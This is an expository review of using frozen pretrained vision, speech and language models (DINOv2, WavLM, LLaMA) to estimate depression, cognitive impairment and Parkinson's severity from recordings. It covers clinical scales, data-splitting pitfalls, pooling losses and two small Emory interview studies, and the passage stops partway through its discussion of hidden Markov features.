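# Pretrained vision, speech and language models as feature extractors for measuring health and behaviour

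## What is measured, and what the claim of transfer assumes

Automated assessment of behaviour uses software to estimate a person's health from a recording, such as a video of the face, a sample of speech or the transcript of an interview. The estimate usually replaces a score that would otherwise come from a clinician or a questionnaire. For years researchers worked mostly with measurements they had designed themselves, like the pitch of the voice or the length of pauses. Many now use large models that technology companies trained for non-medical purposes, such as DINOv2 for images, WavLM for speech and LLaMA for text. They run recordings of patients through these models and use the resulting numbers to estimate depression, cognitive impairment or the severity of Parkinson's disease. The claim of transfer is that this works without training the large model on the clinical task.

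### The scales

Depression research relies heavily on the Patient Health Questionnaire, which patients fill in themselves. The nine-question version, the PHQ-9, asks how often in the past two weeks they have had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep or loss of appetite. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians would find those numbers easy to remember. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts and has a maximum score of 24. Researchers usually count a score of 10 or more on either version as a positive screen.

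The Clinical Dementia Rating depends on an interviewer instead. A trained rater talks to the patient and to someone who knows the patient well, then judges six areas: memory, orientation, judgment and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The Knight ADRC, the Alzheimer's research centre at Washington University in St. Louis that trains raters, describes it as a five-point scale, with 0 for no impairment, 0.5 for questionable or very mild dementia, and 1, 2 and 3 for mild, moderate and severe dementia.

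The usual instrument for Parkinson's disease is the MDS-UPDRS, a rating scale from the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society (2008). One of its four parts is a physical examination in which the examiner scores each sign from 0 to 4, with the instruction to "rate what you see." For facial expression, a 1 means only that the patient blinks less often than normal, and a 4 means that the face is mask-like and the lips stay parted most of the time. For finger tapping, the patient taps index finger on thumb ten times, as fast and as wide as possible. The score depends partly on when the taps begin to get smaller, with a 1 if this happens near the end, a 2 if midway, and a 3 if right after the first tap.

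That instruction puts the motor examination very close to what a camera records, because the score is based on what happened in front of it. The PHQ-9 is much further from what a camera records. Two weeks of bad sleep do not appear in a ten-minute video, so a model can use only any traces they leave in the face, voice or choice of words. The dementia rating falls between the two, since the rater hears the patient talk but also hears a relative's account, which no recording of the patient contains.

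### Three kinds of label

Some models for "depression detection" predict a self-report score, others a clinician's rating of severity, and others a diagnosis. Guan and Yin (2026), in *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, insist on separating these targets and add a fourth, the temporary state of stress or emotion that an experimenter provokes in a laboratory.

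A high questionnaire score is not enough to diagnose depression. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) describes the semi-structured interview as the reference standard in research. A trained diagnostician assesses symptoms, applies clinical judgment and rules out other explanations for them, which a questionnaire cannot do. In the original PHQ-9 study, a mental health professional who had not seen the scores interviewed 580 primary care patients. Of the 103 who had scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. A model that perfectly predicted which patients scored 10 or more would have flagged 67 people without major depression.

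The threshold of 10 is not a natural boundary either. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pools 100 studies with 44,503 participants. The cut-off that best separated people with and without major depression ranged from 3 to 18 across studies, with a median of 10.

Clinicians' ratings avoid some of these problems, but clinicians do not always agree with each other, and they see a patient only occasionally, while a phone can record one daily. *A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders* used assessments by eight psychiatric researchers. If two assessments two weeks apart gave the same score, it assigned that score to every day between them. Most of the daily labels in such a dataset are therefore assumptions, because no clinician saw the patient on those days.

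Good papers limit their claims to what their labels measure. *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples* had only PHQ-9 scores from 5 to 14, and states that its findings concern symptoms and should not be extended directly to patients with a clinical diagnosis.

### Small datasets, and why pretrained models appeal

In *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for models that predict a clinician's judgment from voice. They searched three databases in March 2026, found 2,463 records, and kept studies that used voice alone, had at least 50 participants and took their labels from a clinician. The last criterion excluded DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of English-language interviews with PHQ-8 labels. The remaining 34 studies reported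 37 evaluations of a model on a dataset.

Thirteen of the 37 evaluations (35%) had fewer than 100 participants. The median was 118, and only three had more than 1,000. The reviewers had excluded studies with fewer than 50 people, so the typical study in the field is probably smaller.

Clinical recordings are slow and expensive to collect, and the people who can label them are often scarce. In *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that dementia studies often work with tens to hundreds of minutes of speech, which is very little by the standards of speech recognition. They also report that, across 59 speech-based classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, reported accuracy was lower on larger datasets, although a sound method should improve with more data. They attribute this to test data leaking into training, researchers' freedom to try many analyses,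 and the habit of publishing only the models that did well.

With so few people, a researcher cannot train a large neural network from scratch. An older approach is to use handcrafted features, which are measures that people define in advance. For speech, these include the variability of pitch, the energy of the voice and the length of pauses, all of which tend to change in depression. For faces, they include the strength of particular muscle movements. Each feature has a name and can be checked by a clinician, but the approach is limited to features that somebody has already thought of. Twenty-one of the 37 evaluations in the 2026 review used only handcrafted features.

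The Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training usually needs no human labels, so it can use enormous collections of ordinary images, speech or text. The model converts each input into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that places similar inputs near each other. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning.

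Pretrained models appeal to a clinical team because the training that needs the most data and computation is already done. The team leaves the model's weights unchanged (a frozen model), computes an embedding for each recording and trains only a small model on the embeddings. The smallest common choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The alternative, fine-tuning, trains the large model further on the patients' data, which brings back the problem of too few patients. However, the 2021 report notes that when one model is reused everywhere, every application inherits its defects.

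### Reading an AUC

Studies that sort patients from controls often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every patient scores higher than every control.

The AUC is unstable when the test set is small. *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (2025) used 42 people from MODMA, a Mandarin dataset, for training and ten for testing, five with depression and five without. Those ten people form 25 patient–control pairs. If the patient scores higher in 20 of them, the AUC is 0.80, and one more such pair raises it to 0.84.

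An AUC also doesn't reflect how common the illness is. The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95 against the professional's interview. At the threshold of 10, it correctly identified 88% of people with major depression and 88% of those without. But only about one in three people above the threshold had the diagnosis, because only 41 of the 580 patients had major depression. In a study with equal numbers of people with and without major depression, the same error rates would make about 88% of positives correct, and research datasets tend to be closer to that balance than a doctor's patients are.

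In the 2026 voice review, 16 of the 37 evaluations gave an AUC, with a median of 0.861 and a maximum of 1.000. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues warn that small samples and the lack of outside testing inflate such figures. A perfect score in a dataset of this kind is better treated as a reason to check the method. The PHQ-9, a nine-question paper questionnaire, did better than the typical voice model, although the comparison is not like for like.

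### Why the split must follow the person

Researchers test a model on data that it did not see in training, but one person supplies many pieces of data. Each MODMA participant has 29 audio files, and teams often cut recordings further. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) cut speech into three-second chunks that overlap by half, and gave each chunk its speaker's label. One common way of cutting up DAIC-WOZ yields 6,545 segments from only 189 participants.

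If chunks from one person land in both the training and the test data, the model can recognise the person and recall the label. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If one whole person is held out at a time, accuracy is about 50%, because the slow healthy walker is classified as ill and the faster patient as healthy. If each person is recorded ten times and the records are shuffled, accuracy is 100%, because the training data contain nine other records from the same person at exactly the same speed as each test record. The model can then match speeds to individuals without learning anything about Parkinson's disease.

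The same thing happens with real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six everyday activities from smartphone recordings of 30 people. When they shuffled the records, so that the same people were in the training and test data, the error was 2% even with data from only two people. When they tested the classifier on people left out of training, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. Almost half of the clinical studies of phones and wearable sensors that they reviewed had shuffled records.

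The remedy is to split the data by participant, so that no person appears in both the training and test sets. This matters especially for speech models, whose embeddings carry a lot of information about the speaker's identity. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw the accuracy of a probe on a frozen speech model drop from 76.75% to 54.06% when they removed the shared speakers. Researchers still make the mistake of splitting by segment instead of by person, and Muntean-Codrea and colleagues had to exclude 32 evaluations for this reason.

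### The argument for transfer

If a team reports that a linear probe on a frozen model estimates depression from interviews, and proposes to use the probe in clinics, the proposal depends on six premises.

1. The embedding contains information about the behaviour that matters.
2. That information survives pooling, the step (usually an average over time) that reduces a long recording to one list of numbers per person.
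3. A simple classifier can read it from the few patients available.
4. What the classifier reads is the illness and not a confound, something else that differs between patients and controls, such as the microphone.
5. The reading is stable, so that an unchanged person gets much the same result again.
6. The reading holds in other populations, including other clinics and languages.

Any one of these premises can fail while the other five hold. When the information is missing, averaged away or unreadable, accuracy is poor and the team knows something is wrong. A confound, however, raises accuracy. Instability and failure in other populations may not show up at all, because an ordinary study records each person once, in one place. So a good result on a single dataset, even one split by participant, does little to support the premises about confounds, stability and other populations.

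Preprocessing can remove information before the model receives anything. Video software commonly aligns each face to a standard position, which also removes head movements. Guan and Yin cite a study of clinical interviews in which people's heads moved less, and more slowly, when their depression was more severe. If alignment has removed that signal, a classifier cannot recover it.

Averaging embeddings over frames preserves the order of events only to the extent that each embedding already covers a stretch of time. This matters for finger tapping, where the examiner's score depends on whether the taps shrink. If one hand's taps shrink steadily from wide to narrow and another's grow from narrow to wide, the average opening is the same for both hands.

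When an embedding has a thousand numbers and a study has 118 people, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups in the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. The embedding may well contain information that distinguishes the groups, but there are so many ways to fit 118 people that the fitted probe may fail on new people.

A participant-wise split does not remove confounds, as M. A. Little pointed out in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. If a hospital recorded all its patients in one room and all its controls in another, a model can learn to tell the rooms apart, and it will do equally well on new people recorded in the same two rooms. Guan and Yin describe a real warning sign of this problem. When researchers examined which parts of the image drove a model's depression estimates, headsets and microphones stood out.

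Stability is a separate requirement, and questionnaires set a fairly high standard for it. When a professional asked patients the PHQ-9 questions again by telephone within 48 hours, the two scores correlated at 0.84. A model could separate 50 patients from 50 controls on one afternoon, but its scores could still vary too much from day to day to show whether one patient is getting better.

Guan and Yin call transfer to other populations "an empirical hypothesis", and researchers have seldom tested it. Only 12 of the 37 evaluations in the 2026 voice review included external validation, meaning a test on a separately collected dataset. In nine of those 12, researchers tested a finished model on a second existing dataset, and in the other three they tested it on patients newly recruited for the purpose. Of the 37 evaluations, 23 used Chinese-language recordings. The reviewers found one evaluation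 that properly tested a model across both datasets and languages, and the model's performance fell substantially.

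## How DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA turn a recording into numbers

The information in an embedding depends on the model's training task. DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA all learned through self-supervised training, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. Engineers hide or alter part of an image, a recording or a text, and adjust the network's weights until it fills in that part well. The tasks differ, so the three models' embeddings probably preserve different information about a patient.

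### DINOv2: two crops of one photograph

DINOv2 is an image model from Meta (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Each layer then updates every patch's numbers using those of the other patches. The network also has one extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up as a summary of the whole image.

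Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Slightly simplified, one step goes like this:

1. Cut several random crops, some large and some small, from one photograph.
2. Distort each crop at random, for example by flipping it, shifting its colours or blurring it.
3. Run one crop through the student and a different one through the teacher.
4. Convert each class token into probabilities over about 128,000 "prototypes", which are categories without names that take shape during training.
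5. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
6. Set the teacher's weights to a slow running average of the student's.

The student's error is −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each prototype. If there were only two prototypes and the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1, a student that gave them 0.5 and 0.5 would have an error of 0.69. A student that matched the teacher would have an error of 0.33, the lowest possible for those teacher probabilities. A correction to the teacher's scores stops the two networks from agreeing simply by giving every image the same answer.

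This scheme comes from the first DINO model, which Meta described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). DINOv2 adds a second task, in which the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for patches that only the teacher can see. Without this task, the model did almost 3 points worse at labelling the parts of an image, but its accuracy at naming the main object hardly changed.

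The objective encourages the network to represent whatever two crops of a photograph have in common, such as the kind of object and its texture, and to ignore whatever the distortions change. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the DINO models, notes that choosing the distortions relies on prior knowledge about images and can strongly affect the result. With faces, random flips might teach the network to ignore which side of the mouth droops. The choice of distortions may matter less in very large models, since *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) used DINOv2's algorithm to argue that training at scale can work without hand-picked distortions.

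DINOv2 is trained to give matching outputs for different crops of one photograph. A facial expression is the same in every crop, so this training does not teach the model to discard it. But the person's identity, glasses and background are also the same in every crop, and they help the model match the crops at least as much as the expression does.

The training images probably showed few clear facial expressions. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images, blurred the identifiable faces, and kept images that resembled those in existing research collections. Those collections covered everyday objects, landmarks, food, cars, aircraft, pets and street scenes, but none was a face dataset. The final training set had 142 million images. Still, these models learn some things they were not explicitly trained to learn. A linear classifier could estimate objects' distance from the camera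 using the frozen embeddings, although DINOv2 was trained without distance labels.

Two successors to DINOv2 were in use by 2026. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) reports a larger version that fixes a known fault, the gradual degradation of patch embeddings during long training. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark on ultrasound images, DINOv3 learned from 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. The other successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of internet video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the V-JEPA method hides regions of a clip across space and time and trains the network to predict their embeddings, not their pixels. This objective therefore rewards the network for capturing movement, which a still photograph cannot show.

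### WavLM: guessing the hidden sounds

WavLM (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a speech model from Microsoft, also learns by filling in gaps. Its first layers turn the sound wave into one list of numbers, called a frame, every 20 milliseconds. In the large version, 24 transformer layers then refine each frame using the frames around it and output 1,024 numbers per frame.

Speech has no ready-made units for a network to predict, so WavLM creates labels with HuBERT, an earlier speech model. It runs clean recordings through HuBERT, groups the resulting frames into clusters of similar sounds, and uses each frame's cluster number as its label. Stretches of each recording are then hidden, and WavLM is trained to predict the labels of the hidden frames from the rest.

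The new element was denoising. In 20% of the training utterances, the team mixed another sound into up to half of the recording. The added sound was a second person talking in about nine out of ten of these mixtures and background noise in the rest. The labels still came from the clean original, so the network could do well only by following the main speaker and ignoring everything else.

The objective therefore rewards information about which sounds the main speaker makes, and about that speaker's voice, because the network needs the voice to tell two people apart. It doesn't directly reward information about mood or effort, but the model's output still contains some. Chen and colleagues froze the large model and trained small models on its output for a range of speech tasks. Emotion recognition reached 70.6% accuracy, against 35.4% from a plain sound spectrum. Speaker identification reached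 95.5%, so a clinical classifier that uses the large model's output also receives a lot of information about who is talking.

WavLM's 94,000 hours of training speech were all in English. About 60,000 came from audiobooks, 24,000 from the European Parliament, and 10,000 from a mix of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube recordings. Much of this is prepared speech by fluent speakers, which is very different from a depressed patient answering questions at home. Most of the evaluations in the 2026 voice review also used recordings in Chinese, which WavLM was not trained on.

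### LLaMA: predicting the next word

LLaMA is a family of language models that Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta (*LLaMA*, 2023) trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 1.4 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

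This objective rewards the model for using anything in the text so far that helps predict the rest, including grammar, subject and tone. For example, a model that represents the low mood in "I used to love gardening, but lately I" will predict the next words better than one that does not. This is a reason to expect some trace of depression in the embedding of a transcript, even though the model was not trained to detect it.

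LLaMA's training objective cannot reward information that is missing from the text. A transcript does not record a flat voice, and it records a four-second pause before an answer only if the transcription software notes it. The training text was mostly written language. Web pages made up 82% of it, and the rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site.

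LLaMA's largest version has 65 billion weights and 80 layers, and it represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Those numbers depend only on that token and the text before it, so only the last token's numbers reflect the whole document. To get one embedding for a document, researchers often use the last token's numbers or average the numbers across all tokens. Meta has since released Llama 3 and later versions, which are still pretrained to predict the next token.

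### From a half-hour interview to one row of numbers

*Multimodal Mental Health Digital Biomarker Analysis From Remote Interviews* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024) applied all three models to video interviews with 73 people at Emory University. The pipeline is typical. Software finds and crops the face in one video frame per second, and DINOv2 turns each crop into 1,024 numbers. WavLM processes the patient's side of the audio. Amazon's transcription service writes out the patient's words, and LLaMA-65B turns the whole transcript into a single embedding. The team used speech and text only from the open-ended part of the interview, so that the patients' answers to the depression questionnaire could not leak into the features.

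For a patient who talks for 30 minutes, the sizes are as follows.

| Channel | Model | Embeddings | Numbers in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, one crop per second | DINOv2 | 1,800 | 1,024 |
| Speech, 50 frames per second | WavLM | 90,000 | 1,024 |
| Transcript | LLaMA-65B | 1 | 8,192 |

(Jiang and colleagues print 8,196 for the transcript, but LLaMA's own paper gives 8,192.)

That is about 94 million numbers for one person. The team shrank them by pooling, which meant averaging the 1,800 face embeddings into one and the speech embeddings into another. This leaves 10,240 numbers per person with all three channels side by side. A small classifier is then trained to predict the diagnosis or questionnaire result from them. For these long lists the team used gradient boosting, which here adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees.

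The researchers kept only the average of each embedding over time, because with 73 people, more numbers would have made overfitting more likely. For shorter lists of features, such as the estimated strength of each facial muscle movement, they also kept the standard deviation.

Jiang and colleagues write that they cut the audio into separate 20-millisecond segments and computed a WavLM embedding for each. WavLM normally processes a much longer stretch of audio and produces one frame per 20 milliseconds, with each frame reflecting the speech around it. They may have been describing these frames loosely. If they instead fed in the segments one at a time, the model had no surrounding speech to use as context, and the embeddings would be very different.

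### What averaging over time loses

Suppose Anna and Ben each smile for 6 minutes of a 30-minute interview. Anna smiles only during the first 6 minutes, while Ben smiles for 2 seconds out of every 10. If a smile counts as 1 and a neutral face as 0, both have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

Anna smiled once and Ben 180 times. A clinician would notice the difference immediately, but if the two had identical faces, their average DINOv2 embeddings would not show it. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so both averages would be one fifth of the smiling embedding plus four fifths of the neutral one.

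Measures of timing can recover it. For their shorter lists, Jiang and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment to one of a few recurring states. They then measured how long each person spent in each state and counted how often they entered it. Anna and Ben spend equal time in the smiling state, but Anna enters it once and Ben enters it 180 times. In the Emory data, such features often did better than averages for facial expression, as the next section describes.

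Sampling video frames loses information before any averaging. The resting tremor of Parkinson's disease has 4 to 6 cycles a second, and capturing 6 cycles a second takes more than 12 frames a second. At one frame a second, a tremor of exactly 5 cycles a second looks still because every frame catches the movement at the same point, and a tremor of 4.9 cycles a second looks like a slow movement that repeats every ten seconds. Most blinks, which count towards the Parkinson's rating of facial expression, fall between frames because they last a fraction of a second.

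DINOv2 does not handle timing, so Oquab and colleagues had to do so themselves when they tested it on video. They took eight frames from each clip. For two collections of everyday actions, they averaged the eight embeddings and trained a linear classifier on the result. The version with 1,024-number embeddings reached 90.5% and 76.3% accuracy. For Something-Something v2, where recognising the actions depends more on movement, they joined the eight embeddings end to end to preserve their order. The same version reached only 35.6%, and their largest model reached 38.3%.

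*World Models* reports that V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, reached 77.3% on the same collection. The tests used different classifiers, so the training data may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is very large.

Both remedies are hard to apply to interviews. Joining 1,800 face embeddings end to end would give 1.8 million numbers per person. Jiang and colleagues chose an image model over a video model because video models worked best on clips of a few seconds, and their interviews lasted about an hour.

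### Layer, segment length and pooling in speech models

Averaging WavLM's frames loses less information, since each frame already reflects the surrounding speech. But researchers still have to choose which layer to use, how long each speech segment should be, and how to combine the segments.

Different layers hold different information. Chen and colleagues learned a separate weighted mix of layers for each task. In the large WavLM, the top layers had the most weight in tasks about the content of speech, and the middle layers had the most in tasks about the speaker. Using the last layer by default may therefore be a poor choice.

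*Self-Supervised Representations in Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2023) compared layers of speech models on DAIC-WOZ, the English interviews with questionnaire labels. The researchers froze a smaller WavLM with 12 layers, averaged the frames within each utterance, and trained a small network on the sequence of utterances. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged people who are depressed with the share of depressed people who are flagged. Averaged over 20 training runs, F1 was 0.545 with layer 2, 0.700 with layer 8 and 0.647 with layer 12. An upper-middle layer also did best in two other speech models.

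The test set had only 35 interviews, 12 of them from depressed people, so these differences may be less reliable than their size suggests. Labelling everyone as depressed would give an F1 of 0.51. The researchers also picked the best layer on the same 35 interviews they used for scoring, which biases the best result upward.

How they trained the small network mattered more than which layer they used. They enlarged the training set by cutting each interview into many overlapping parts. With embeddings from the last layer of the frozen model, F1 rose from 0.451 with 100 parts per depressed person to 0.679 with 1,000.

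The choice of layer mattered much less in *Probing Mental Health Information in Speech Foundation Models* (2024), which tested frozen versions of three other speech models, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, on two datasets. One covered 860 French speakers from the general population, with questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and insomnia. The other covered 118 Italian speakers, 64 of them diagnosed with depression by a psychiatrist. Prediction performance varied little between layers, except that the last layer was sometimes clearly worse or, for one model, better.

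The researchers cut each recording into windows of 0.5 to 20 seconds, trained a linear classifier on the windows, and pooled its predictions instead of the embeddings. Half-second windows did badly everywhere. For the French speakers, 5-second windows were best, with an F1 of 0.48 for HuBERT and 0.45 for Whisper, compared with 0.24 and 0.33 for 20-second windows. For the Italian speakers, 20-second windows scored best, although anything from 5 seconds up did nearly as well.

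The best way to pool the scores from a recording's windows also differed between the two groups. If nine windows score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the mean is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.9. The maximum always worked best for the French speakers, while the mean or something between the two worked best for the Italian patients.

The researchers suggest that symptoms in the general population are milder and appear only occasionally, so averaging hides them. They also suspected that the low number of positive cases in the French data partly explained the advantage of the maximum, which shrank when they balanced the groups. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of windows, so people who talk for longer may score higher regardless of their health.

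Copying any of these settings would be a mistake. The study compared 77 combinations per model (seven window lengths and eleven ways of pooling), and the French test set had 129 people. With so many combinations tested on so few people, the best one will look better than it is. A team that needs to choose a layer or window should do so using only its training data, then use the test set once.

### Small signals within a single image

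Video is pooled twice. The network first condenses a few hundred patches in each image into one class token, and these tokens are then averaged over time. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, measured how much signal is lost in the first step. They studied chest X-rays, so their result is only a warning that the same could happen with faces.

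Researchers took five frozen vision models, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, and a pool of 492,724 X-rays. They made a tiny change to half the images, such as blurring a spot 4 pixels wide in an image 1,024 pixels wide, then trained a linear classifier to tell changed images from unchanged ones. For the blurred spot, the AUC with the class token was 0.50 (chance) for every model, and averaging all the patches did no better. Averaging only the patches that covered the spot gave an AUC of nearly 1.0.

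That last, near-perfect score looks too good, and some of it may come from how the researchers selected patches. On one of the datasets, a network fine-tuned on the raw pixels around the known spot reached an AUC of only 0.685 for the same blur, and a frozen general-purpose model should not easily beat that.

The test on real disease is more convincing. It used 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around calcifications, nodules and masses, and compared these boxes with random regions of similar size from X-rays without that type of lesion. With DINOv2's class token, the AUC was 0.658 for calcifications, 0.724 for nodules and 0.562 for masses. With only the patches inside the boxes, it was 0.928, 0.900 and 0.948. Across all five models, the AUC from these patches was never below 0.899. The class token had therefore lost much of the information about lesions that the patches contained.

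However, this only works if somebody has already marked the lesion, and in practice finding it is most of the work. With faces, a team could pool the patches around the mouth and eyes without a clinician's help, because existing software can locate them. Muthyala and colleagues did not test this, and a slight change at the corner of the mouth may be easier or harder to detect than a nodule.

### Four meanings of "without task-specific training"

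Researchers use this phrase, or similar ones, for procedures that need very different amounts of patient data.

Prompting needs the least labelled data. The researcher describes the task, gives the model a transcript and asks for a rating. Touvron and colleagues call this zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains between 1 and 64. Neither changes the model's weights, but the examples still help. On a set of factual questions, LLaMA-65B answered 23.8% correctly with no examples and 39.9% with 64. A few-shot prompt that includes labelled examples from patients therefore uses clinical data, even though the model isn't trained on them.

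A linear probe needs labelled patients to learn its weights. The standard evidence that frozen DINOv2 embeddings work well with a linear probe comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where the version with 1,024-number embeddings reached 86.3% accuracy. But that probe learned from about 1.28 million labelled images, roughly ten thousand times the 118 participants in a typical voice study. Oquab and colleagues also tried 52 settings and reported the best result.

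A trained head is a model fitted to the output of a frozen one. Examples are Jiang and colleagues' decision trees and the small network in the 2023 depression study, which had about 300,000 weights and was trained on 107 interviews. Such studies do not train the speech model, but a head of that size still has enough capacity to memorise the patients it was trained on.

Fine-tuning adjusts the most weights, 317 million in WavLM's large version. It raised the largest DINOv2 model's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, though this is weak evidence about patient data. Fine-tuning on the patients' labels is clearly task-specific training. The 2023 depression study is a borderline case because it fine-tuned WavLM to recognise emotions in podcasts, then froze it again before using it for depression. That model had never been trained on depression labels, but it was no longer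 the general-purpose original.

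## Two interview studies that tested all three models

Researchers at Emory University have twice compared DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA-65B with simpler features from the same recordings, and the simpler features usually performed better. Jiang and colleagues ran the first test on the interviews with 73 adults described in the previous section. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which used video chats with 39 people over 75. Several researchers worked on both studies. The results are only weak evidence against the claim that pretrained features transfer, because the studies were small and their methods favoured the simpler features.

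### Psychiatric interviews with 73 adults

Jiang and colleagues recruited English speakers aged 18 to 65 from an online volunteer registry and an outpatient clinic. Participants joined by Zoom on their own laptop, tablet or phone. Of 84 recruits, 11 dropped out of the analysis, nine of them because of technical failures. The team then set its classifiers four yes-or-no tasks:

- a current or recent mental health condition, according to a structured diagnostic interview (51 people with, 22 without)
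- past or current major depression, according to the same interview (38 and 18)
- a PHQ-9 score above 10 (24 and 43)
- a score above 10 on the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire (16 and 49)

The competing features came from smaller, more specialised tools. One network estimated seven emotions from each frame of the face, and another estimated 12 muscle movements. Two language models rated each utterance for emotion and for positive or negative tone. Standard audio software measured the energy and spectrum of the voice. The researchers also estimated heart rate from the video, since facial skin changes colour slightly with each pulse.

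They tested each set of features with five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the people and testing on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. The table gives the average AUCs. "Chance" means that the classifier did not do significantly better than guessing.

| Features | Any condition | Major depression | PHQ-9 above 10 | GAD-7 above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
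| Face: DINOv2 | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Face: expressions, averaged | chance | chance | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Face: expressions, hidden Markov | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Voice: WavLM | chance | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Voice: acoustics, averaged | chance | chance | 0.68 | chance |
| Voice: acoustics, hidden Markov | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Text: LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
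| Text: sentiment, averaged | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Text: sentiment, hidden Markov | 0.62 | 0.64 | chance | 0.65 |
| Heart rate, hidden Markov | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Age, gender, race, education | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

DINOv2 never beat chance. Jiang and colleagues had partly expected this, because they thought an average over a whole interview would mostly reflect the texture and appearance of the face. They also tried FaRL, pretrained on faces, and MARLIN, pretrained on videos of faces, but neither did better in preliminary tests.

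LLaMA did much better than DINOv2. The sentiment scores did clearly better than LLaMA on the two clinical diagnoses and slightly worse on the two questionnaires. For major depression, LLaMA's result of 0.53 was no better than the result from age, gender, race and education.

Combining channels gave the best results. The team let the separate classifiers vote, leaving out any that did not beat chance on a validation set, and got AUCs of 0.82, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.72. Of the people this combined model flagged whose PHQ-9 score was 10 or lower, 85% had a current or past clinical diagnosis. However, 51 of the 73 participants had a recent diagnosis, so a model that flagged people at random would also have picked many people with a diagnosis.

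Embeddings that contain useful information could still fail to beat chance in a study this small. With 51 people in one group and 22 in the other, the AUC of a useless feature has a standard deviation of about 0.07 from one sample of people to the next, so a feature with a true AUC of 0.6 could easily look like chance.

### How the hidden Markov features work

The hidden Markov features are the ones that told Anna and Ben apart in the previous section: the time a person spends in each of a few recurring states, and the number of visits to each. Nobody observes the states directly, so the model has to infer them. Let x_t be the measurements at second t, such as the strengths of the emotions and muscle movements, and let z_t be the state at that second. The model has two parts:

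- The next state depends only on the current one: P(z_t = j | z_{t−1} = i) = A_ij.
- In state k, the measurements follow a normal distribution with that state's own mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k.

Software fits A, μ and Σ to the recordings without using any diagnoses, then computes each person's most likely sequence of states. Both Emory studies used four states.

If one person's sequence is 1 1 2 2 2 1 3 4 4 4, the person spends 3, 3, 1 and 3 steps in the four states and visits them 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, so the whole recording is reduced to eight numbers. The states have no agreed meaning. Jiang and colleagues chose four to allow for symptomatic, asymptomatic and uncertain periods plus padding, but they warn that the fitted states may not match these.

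Padding is the weak point of this method. Recordings differ in length, so the team added zeros to the end of each one to match the longest. If the zeros all fall into one state, the time spent in that state reveals the interview's length. The visit counts also depend on length because they are totals, not rates.

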